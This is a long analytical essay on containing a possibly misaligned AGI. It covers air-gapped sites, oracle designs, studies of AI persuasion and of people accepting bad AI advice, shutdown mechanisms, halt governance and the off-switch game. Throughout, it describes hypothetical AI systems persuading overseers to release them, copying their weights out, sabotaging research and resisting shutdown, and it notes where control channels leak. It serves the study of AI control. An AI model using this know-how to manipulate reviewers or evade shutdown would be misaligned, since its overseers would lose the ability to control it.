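The SL5 draft, the best public plan for an air-gapped AI site, is mainly about keeping spies out. It also considers an AI that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, which it treats as a form of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against spies to help against such an AI, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

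### Two models that already run in isolation

Microsoft spent eighteen months building its isolated GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, said in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) that the service ran on a special network open only to the US government. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, and all of them would be inside its logical perimeter unless someone reviewed its answers first. When the service went live in May 2024, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

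The model was static: it could read the files people gave it but did not learn from them. Microsoft wanted this for secrecy, because a model that learned from one analyst's documents might reveal them to another who had no right to see them. A static model also suits containment, because its operators know that its weights are the same ones they tested, although they still do not know how it will respond to a new document.

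The second case is at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Most of Venado's AI work runs on 2,560 Nvidia "superchips". The machine spent its first year on open science, including research on materials and disease, and moved to a classified network in early 2025. Its users now study subjects such as the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats.

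Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine, so Venado too is isolated from the public but not from a large professional community. The announcement mentions a classified network but not an air gap in the strict sense. The laboratories wanted to use the model on secret problems, and nobody thought o3 itself needed containing. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had promised "o1 or another o-series model", which left room to install whichever version was newest.

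Such replacements have since become routine. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. Users of Maven, a military data system, already had newer versions of ChatGPT. A classified network can evidently take in new commercial models quite quickly, and each model contains whatever its maker put in it, knowingly or not.

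### Training a model behind the gap

To run a finished model on an isolated network, staff have to bring in the weights once and load them on to enough chips. Training a frontier model on such a network is a much larger undertaking, and no company or government is publicly known to have done it.

RAND estimated in 2024 that training GPT-4 had taken thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip working for a year). Venado's chips are faster than those available when OpenAI trained GPT-4, but a job of that size would probably still have occupied the entire machine for months. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and companies now train its successors in far larger data centres, some of which draw as much electricity as a city.

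An isolated project could not easily spread this work over several smaller sites. Training normally requires the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, and the SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues offer the speculative example of sites that train separately and combine their results once a day by courier, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax the rules.

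Training data is easier to bring into an isolated network than to check. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4 learned from more than ten terabytes, which fits on a few disks, although models that learn from video need much more. An attacker may have planted something in the data to corrupt the model, so the SL5 draft calls for holding all outside material in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

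Training a model also takes many more specialists than running one, and the sponsor would have to vet them. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and says the government probably couldn't complete background checks on many of them. Even a standard check can take months or years.

Most concrete plans therefore begin with sites for running models that have already been trained. The IFP essay proposes small government pilot sites that could not train a large model from scratch. They would serve government users and, in an emergency, could house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help operate them, as at the national laboratories. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026)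 likewise sets out a design for SL5 sites that run trained models. It includes data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Starting with such sites is sensible, but until the full-scale sites exist, a model can be isolated only after it has been trained.

### What isolation costs the researchers

Isolation slows researchers down, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and office culture. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features such as a link between the AI and an email inbox. The estimate is one person's impression, and because it concerns GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, it is better evidence about restrictive government software than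 about air gaps. An air-gapped network would probably have many of the same restrictions, though, and would also rule out web searches.

Recruitment could suffer too. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than obey an order to live in rural North Dakota.

Supporters of isolation reply that intelligence services and armed forces already work this way. Programmers in the Israeli military, for example, write software on air-gapped networks for years at a time. They find it annoying but manage, and most keep the secrets because they understand why secrecy matters. America's National Security Agency tightened its rules after Edward Snowden's leaks and now requires two people to approve high-risk tasks. These examples are good evidence that skilled people can do serious technical work under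 such conditions, but weaker evidence that they could keep pace with commercial rivals who work without these restrictions.

The burden might also fall on fewer people than critics suppose. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the weights, but containing an AGI is more demanding because the rules must also cover anyone who talks to the system, even if they cannot copy it.

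Early preparation could reduce the disruption further. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for the head of security at an AI company, recommends starting with work that does not yet inconvenience anyone. The company could lay extra network cables for later use. With employees' consent, it could find out which websites they rely on, then download a copy of Wikipedia and offer some of them a separate computer for social media. Engineers could try a more secure way of accessing the weights and report problems while the old one was still available. If the company waits for an emergency, engineers will have to use whatever the security team can build in a few days.

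As programmers come to depend on AI tools from many companies, working on an isolated network without them becomes harder. An AI company can bring its own models onto the network, but it would need a separate arrangement for every other supplier's product.

Thiergart and colleagues expect leading companies to get more of their value from AI that does research internally, and less from selling access to customers. Such a company would lose less by disconnecting from outside networks, since its most productive researchers would be the AI systems that the air gap was meant to contain, and they would already be on the isolated network.

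## Passing information in and out by hand

The 2022 forum comment gives the example of using an isolated AGI to improve car production. Staff load the material they have chosen and decide whether to grant any request for more. Reviewers then read the AGI's recommendation. If they approve it, people carry it out themselves. Otherwise, the reviewers may ask for another. If the AGI recommended a factory that it would run by remote control, the commenter would refuse to build the factory and ask for the product's drawings and data sheets, so that people could make the product in the usual way.

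The commenter wants people to control what information the AGI receives because no intelligence can deduce everything from first principles. Supply chains, for example, are full of arbitrary human choices that an AGI could learn about only from documents. The argument is weaker for today's models because their training data already contains much about the outside world. Input controls can still keep secrets and recent events from such a model, but a defence sponsor would probably want to use it for work that involves them.

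### An answer is also an influence

An AGI used this way is close to an oracle, since it can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfect box leaves this one channel open, and that a sufficiently skilled oracle might use it to trick or convince its keepers into giving it more control. Nobody can simply close the channel, because people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. (The philosopher David Chalmers similarly thought a completely "leakproof" system would be pointless.)

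Even an accurate answer can do harm. If an oracle predicts that a company will fail, investors may pull out, which may cause it to fail. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore do well by making self-fulfilling predictions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) maps out which parts of the world a question-answering system would gain by influencing, and concludes that its influence may be less limited than people naively expect. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the risk comes from the oracle's freedom to choose its wording. People who ask about future dangers want a warning that lets them prevent what it predicts, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

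### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is as intelligent as possible, because a solution to the hardest case also covers the easier ones. In their model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from the list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Output *e* is whatever message would eventually lead people to release the oracle. Release earns the highest possible reward, so any oracle intelligent enough to find *e* will choose it.

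If the operators always switched the oracle off before anyone saw its answer, *e* would earn nothing, but neither would a correct answer. The counterfactual oracle solves this by choosing at random when the oracle can earn a reward. Most of the time, the operators shut it down with no reward and only then read its answer. Occasionally, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

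Let *F* be the quantity people asked about and *o* the oracle's answer, and let *I* equal 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the oracle its best average score when it reports its honest expectation of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)². If the oracle thinks a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 loses 4 points on average, while an answer of 4 or 8 loses 8. Since the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of *F* when nobody sees the answer.

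The world in which nobody reads the prediction may differ from the real one. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers reacted to published predictions. A company that would have made a profit of 6 if nobody had read the prediction made 7.8 once the public learned that the oracle had predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. This may not be a drawback for a warning, since a safety team wants to know what will happen if nobody acts.

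The design depends on some demanding conditions. The oracle must optimise only for its reward on the current question, and it must be unable to manipulate the automatic grader. The grader also needs a result it can measure. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is erased, or the grader will have nothing to compare with the prediction. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what happens when they read the second one's answer.

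A defence sponsor could probably meet some of these conditions for a forecast, such as when a shipyard will deliver a vessel. A long engineering plan would be harder, because an automatic system would have to build and test a design that no person had read in order to score the plan during an erasure. The counterfactual oracle therefore suits predictions much better than the kind of recommendation discussed in the 2022 comment.

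### Limiting the oracle to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a small set of possible answers. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no. More generally, its operators list answers they are confident are safe, or estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous and allow only shorter ones. The oracle would still prefer *e*, but it cannot give that answer because it is not on the list.

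People always see the oracle's answer, so its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. The best questions are those whose correct answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it, though Armstrong and O'Rourke say it's enough that the top-ranked answer on the list stays on top. Asking such an oracle to name a promising share is a bad use of it, because investors will then rush to buy that share. To find the most promising of several research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

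The oracle's goal must again be limited to the current question, since otherwise it might give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same problem. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. The full answer may be dangerous even if each half is safe, so this method is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle.

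### What later critics objected to

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that both designs are safe and useful. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, calls that conclusion wrong or misleading. Wei Dai describes the counterfactual oracle as an ordinary machine learning system trained on a random sample of the questions people ask, with the correct answers produced independently of its output. Such a system may still behave badly while it adapts to unfamiliar questions, and when it can't predict exactly, its approximations may be unsafe. Even with a perfect reward formula, training may produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. Wei Dai at first thought a simple, isolated grader would rule out cheating, but came to see the problem as harder after an objection from Alex Turner,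 another contributor.

*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, another forum discussion from the same period, includes a complaint that such schemes depend on "winning a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence. One reader replied that this describes AI safety as a whole. Participants also worried that the oracle would learn slowly. If only one answer in a thousand is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other 999, and the operators may wait months to score the erased one. More frequent erasures would help, but each one deprives the operators of an answer they wanted.

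*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains the world without acting in it, still recommends asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence. It warns that any probability might appear valid if the imagined situation contradicts what the AI has learned. It also suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the answer would do harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete so that none gains by influencing events, but demonstrates this only in a toy setting.

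Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes what seems to me the most basic criticism.

 

A counterfactual answer assumes that nobody will read it, so once people do, it describes the wrong world. Heitzig thinks influence is the point of asking, and sees the danger in letting the oracle choose between accurate answers. A startup's founder might ask how likely the company is to succeed, when announcing 10% would make the probability 10% and announcing 90% would make it 90%. Both answers are accurate, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the founder's future. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has no choice to make. For a simple question, and under a mild assumption, one end of the range is the probability if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is a probability that would be accurate once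 announced.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, move further away from boxing a finished superintelligence by proposing to train a predictor inside the box. They would never reward it for the effects of its answers, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, this method would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest predictor, and they give requirements for preparing the training data but not a finished method.

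### Eight options or 300 pages

The low-bandwidth oracle illustrates the trade-off between information and safety at a manual checkpoint. A choice among eight prepared options carries three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight. A 300-page design carries about 7 million bits, assuming 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character. Either fits easily on a disk that someone can carry across a room in a minute.

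Reading a document takes far longer than carrying it. At ten pages an hour, one reviewer needs 30 hours to read the design, most of a working week. An AGI that wrote 100 words a second would produce the same document, at 500 words a page, in 25 minutes. To keep up, the project would need 72 people reading around the clock, even if only one person read each page. It could hire more reviewers, ask for fewer designs or let some pages through unread.

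Software could help with the reading. The 2022 commenter would not use one AGI to watch another, but would accept simpler AI that turned the contents of the machine's memory into a form people could read. Some answers are also much easier to check than to produce. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however the AGI found it. No equivalent test covers everything that matters in a design for a factory or a submarine.

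When the AGI chooses from eight options written by people, the worst it can do in a single answer is choose the worst option, but it also can't suggest a ninth. The 300-page design might contain an idea that no engineer has had, but also a flaw that no engineer will notice. A sponsor that wants more help from the AGI has to accept more material written by the AGI. Short answers also add up. A project that asked a hundred eight-option questions a day would let out 300 bits daily, compared with the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example.

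### How far AI persuades people

The arithmetic depends on reviewers judging well whatever they have time to read. But in experiments, AI is at least as good as non-experts at changing people's beliefs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In one study it cites, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI, compared with 9 after talking to other people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which AI chatbots moved opinions on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for the human condition.

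AI also persuades people better than human experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In typed conversations lasting about 14 minutes, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as on stated opinions.

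An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is encouraging for manual transfer. When the AI had to write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits removed its advantage, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. But the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and a 300-page document can contain many claims even if it is delivered slowly.

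The people in these conversations judged accuracy poorly, as the share of false claims they heard had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The effects did fade, but that is little help to a reviewer who has to decide within a week. Among people the researchers contacted again, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

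*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence that such experiments overstate the danger in ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

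Reviewers, by contrast, must read the AGI's case on the question they are deciding. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to their situation. It paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. This effect is modest, but several times larger than that of eight weeks of stealth. Unlike the reviewers, the person with authority to shut the AGI down does not have to read what it writes.

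Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention informal role-play trials in which the person playing the oracle surprisingly often persuaded the person playing its supervisor to release it.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Reviewers would need to catch an AGI's mistakes even if it were not trying to persuade anyone. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes set up to give wrong answers. In one experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reported that in another experiment, with 450 people, a small cash bonus and immediate feedback increased how often participants rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. A project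 could pay its reviewers well, but it could seldom tell them immediately whether they had been right about a new design.

A reviewer also has to be willing to say that a question is too hard to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline questions about obscure visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped somewhat, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

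More information on the screen may not help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right three-quarters of the time. People overrode its wrong advice in 35% to 44% of cases, depending on how the interface presented it. The interfaces that led people to reject more bad advice also led them to reject more good advice, so none made them better at telling the two apart.

Requiring several people to approve a plan would reduce errors, but it would also block good advice. The most sceptical group in that experiment accepted 56% of wrong advice and 68% of right advice. If five such people judged independently and any of them could veto a plan, about 6% of wrong advice and only about 14% of right advice would get through. Real reviewers would not be fully independent, since an argument that misleads one of them may well mislead the rest.

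These experiments used ordinary participants, small stakes and questions that mostly had little to do with engineering. A containment project would choose experts, warn them that the system might be hostile and give them days instead of minutes, all of which should help, but its AGI would be more capable than any model in these studies. The results are a good reason to test reviewers on plans with known flaws before relying on them, though they can't reliably predict exactly how often reviewers would fail.

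### Throwing out plans nobody understands

The 2022 commenter's safeguard against clever but dangerous advice is a rule that people should reject any plan they cannot understand. If the AGI proposes to solve climate change with tiny self-directed machines, people can ask for another plan, even if the AGI promises that its own is 99.99% efficient and the best conventional alternative is only 70% efficient.

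This rule is useful, but limited. It requires a plan to be justified and stops reviewers from approving it merely because its author is cleverer than they are. It also favours simpler plans, which leave less room for a hidden flaw.

But the rule excludes only plans that people know they do not understand. An AGI that wanted to mislead its reviewers would have reason to make its plan seem clear. Even without that intention, a fluent explanation can make people overconfident, as it did in Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. A reviewer's feeling of understanding is therefore weak evidence. It would be better to ask reviewers to predict how the design will behave in a test the AGI has not described, and then run the test.

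"Understand" also needs a definition. Requiring one person to understand the whole plan would rule out most modern engineering, since no single engineer understands every part of an airliner. A large design could instead pass if each part had a reviewer who understood it. But parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's problem, so someone would still have to understand how they interact.

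A sponsor might reasonably want to judge an AGI's unexplained plans by trial. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because long experience showed what they did to patients. This approach works when failures are small, visible and quick to appear. It is much riskier when people can try a plan only once, or when the AGI might know which trials they will run.

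Under this rule, human experts will reject little from an AGI that is only slightly better than they are, because they can follow nearly everything it proposes. The further it surpasses them, the more of its best work they will have to reject, unless it can also explain that work in terms they can check.

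## Keeping a person able to stop or destroy the system

Rejecting an AGI's plan leaves the AGI running. The third safeguard lets people shut it down or destroy it. The 2022 forum comment proposed manual power switches in several places, but did not assume that people would reach them in time. Later writers have paid more attention to who would give the order, how sure they would need to be, and what would be left afterwards.

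### Pausing, cutting power and destroying hardware

A pause is a software command, so it does not count as physical shutdown. The computers stay on, but they stop training the model or answering questions, and staff can later resume from the last saved copy.

A person can cut the power without relying on the software, but may need more than one switch, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power failure. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which this backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Anyone meant to be able to stop an AGI therefore needs control of the backup supply too.

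Destroying the hardware is the only one of these measures that nobody can reverse, but it has to include the disks that store the weights. If only the processors were destroyed, the AGI could still run on new ones.

| Measure | Speed | Can people undo it? | What it leaves on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Seconds, if the software obeys | Yes, from the last saved copy | Everything, with the power on |
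| Cutting power | Seconds for each supply, including the backups | Yes, minus any unsaved work | The hardware and the stored weights |
| Destroying hardware | Minutes to days, depending on preparation | No | Nothing usable, if staff destroy the disks too |

What remains of a system after a shutdown matters to investigators as well as to guards. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity. Researchers could use these to try to find out what went wrong. If a project destroyed everything, its next system might fail in the same way. But a later commander could switch a preserved system back on.

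Stopping part of a system may be enough. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre. It suggests looking for the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident, and deciding in advance how to check that it has worked. With an AGI whose goals are unknown, that check may be the hardest part, because guards can't tell from an inactive machine on the site whether a copy exists elsewhere.

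### When a copy exists elsewhere

Destroying an AGI's hardware ends the danger only if no copy of the weights runs anywhere else, because a copy would have the same abilities and goals. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could have trained the original.

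A stored copy does nothing until someone loads it on to a computer, so a backup in the sponsor's own safe is far less worrying than a stolen one. But the sponsor has to know how many backups exist. If it made five and can account for only four, it cannot treat the destruction of its data centre as final. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that weights "cannot be unreleased" once someone has stolen or spread them, and recommends crisis diplomacy in that case with whoever holds them.

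Physical shutdown depends on the air gap having worked until then. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. If a system can do so before people can detect the problem and order a shutdown, they think physical shutdown is unlikely to work.

### How sure people need to be

Stopping an AGI causes some loss even when the alarm is false. Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to disaster, *L* the loss from that disaster, and *C* the loss from stopping. If stopping reliably prevents the disaster, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

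Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000 units. A short pause that loses 1 unit is justified once the probability of disaster exceeds 1/10,000, or 0.01%. Destroying an asset worth 1,000 units is justified only above 10%. If the probability started at 0.01% and doubled every week, a sponsor following this rule would be ready to pause almost at once but would not destroy the system for about ten weeks. Even people who reason perfectly well will therefore wait longer to use a more final measure.

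If a project follows this rule and pauses whenever the probability of disaster reaches 0.01%, 9,999 of every 10,000 pauses will be false alarms. Each will look like a mistake afterwards, and managers will be tempted to raise the threshold. On these numbers, raising it would be wrong unless the pauses turned out to cost more than the managers had assumed.

Longer pauses cause greater losses. If each hour is a loss of 1 unit, a six-week pause is about as great a loss as destroying the asset, and needs equally strong evidence. That is a reason to let almost anyone stop the work for an hour and to involve more senior people as the pause gets longer.

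Once the AGI is off, destroying it has to be better than leaving it off, not just better than letting it run, so destruction is harder to justify. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will later restart the system with disastrous results. Destroying it would avoid an expected loss of 200 units but lose 1,000, so the sponsor should keep it switched off and guard the switch. A possible copy elsewhere further raises the probability of disaster needed to justify destruction. If destruction has only an even chance of ending the danger, the 10% threshold becomes 20%.

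Nobody knows how to estimate *p* for an AGI with much confidence, but this matters least for measures that sacrifice little. An expert who puts the probability of disaster at 0.5% and another who puts it at 20% should both support a one-hour pause, but they will disagree about destroying the machine. A project that relies mainly on its ability to destroy the machine therefore depends on the measure its advisers are least likely to agree on.

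### Who may call a halt

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the fullest public account of how a government project might organise such decisions. In its scenario, the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI more intelligent than people, stay willing to abandon the race if alignment looks too hard, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives.

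Any member of staff, however junior, could stop a training run immediately, without first convincing a manager. The people working directly with a model will probably be the first to see that something is wrong, for example that it is pursuing goals nobody intended, trying to leave its training environment, or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers.

The order to stop or destroy the system would go to one designated person, who would carry it out. Senior staff would take turns in this post and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. This seems a sensible precaution, given how well today's AI persuades people in experiments. It protects the person who carries out the order, but not the staff who must raise the alarm or the officials who decide whether the halt continues. The arrangement also depends on one person being awake,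 reachable and willing to act.

The first halt is easy to obtain but short. Within an hour, the person who called it might have to justify it in writing to the teams responsible for compliance and for monitoring risk. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go within several more hours to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch. The board would make the final decision to extend the halt or resume training. This fits the threshold for halting well, because a more costly halt requires stronger evidence and more senior approval.

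The President would also have the power to halt training without anyone else's agreement, and might learn of a danger before the technical staff do, such as a diplomatic crisis with a rival state alarmed by American progress. But because the data centres are air-gapped, they can have no remote shutdown device, so even the President would have to act through the designated person on the site. A stop ordered from Washington would therefore be slower, and would depend on that person obeying.

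The information must first reach senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows any of a list of worrying abilities. The template for emergency reports is CRITIC, a system dating from 1959 that carries urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver such a message in less than ten minutes.

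### Stop cords and sabotage

Several industries already let junior staff stop expensive work. At Toyota's factories, any production-line worker who suspects a quality or safety problem can pull a cord that halts the line. Construction and manufacturing firms often run "stop-work authority" programmes that let employees refuse dangerous work without fear of punishment. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began to train junior crew to speak up, because investigators kept finding that someone had failed to tell the captain about a problem.

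These are good precedents for giving people near the machine the power to stop it, but they are easier cases. A worker on a car line can usually point to the faulty part, and the factory loses some production while others inspect it. A researcher who distrusts an AGI may have only a strange transcript to show. American law doesn't settle whether that researcher could halt the project. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the same principle would let a contractor refuse their own duties, but not halt a whole project.

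A defence sponsor will also worry about sabotage, since a spy or disgruntled employee could slow the project by claiming a safety concern. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly people could lose control of an AGI. Some writers think an AI improving itself might become vastly superhuman within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but says nobody has thoroughly refuted it, and concludes that the most cautious policy is to let everyone stop work at once. Requiring senior approval to continue a pause after the first hour limits the harm a saboteur could do.

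That seems the better choice as long as an hour of shutdown does little damage. If each hour counts as 1 unit of damage, a saboteur would have to raise a great many false alarms to do as much damage as one missed warning, and the project would know who had raised them.

### Needing permission to continue

A project that stops only when somebody raises an alarm will carry on whenever the evidence is unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore adds checkpoints, where work stops unless the board votes to continue. They might come before and after the main phase of training, before staff start using the model inside the project, and before it gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. One worried employee could also halt training, and resuming it might require another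 supermajority vote.

Civilians would lead the board, which would consist of technical experts and have legal authority from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists could only advise a committee of which they were not full members. The board would rule on whether a step was technically safe and leave questions of strategy to others. An independent audit team would examine the project's safety work for the board, and a separate group would estimate the risk at each checkpoint. A dissenting employee could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

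The plan also includes a geopolitics division that would prepare for an American pause, including telling China about it and, ideally, offering evidence of the danger that prompted it. Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. The plan would also limit how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research so that people can still follow it, since work that moves thirty times faster may need at least thirty times as many hours of review.

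Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a project that kept to these rules would probably have to pause, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more advanced than today's. The project might be unable to continue until researchers made a breakthrough. The likelihood of a pause is the plan's main strength, but also the reason a sponsor might not adopt it. The plan covers who may stop the work in much more detail than how they would do it. Pausing a training run takes a command, so a project that expects an AGI to resist commands would still need a power switch within the designated person's reach.

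### Whether the system would allow it

It would help if the AGI had no incentive to resist shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have a positive reason to let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human, but the human cannot specify exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action without knowing its value to the human. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

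Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, a human who judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The off switch is useful to the robot because the human knows better whether the action is good.

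The robot's incentive to wait shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human errs a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot will wait only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even for a human who never errs.

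Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on convenient assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions and found that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's behaviour as a signal from which the robot learns what the human wants. Neither paper removes the awkward implication that a machine has less reason to defer to the people in charge as it becomes more confident in itself and less confident in them.

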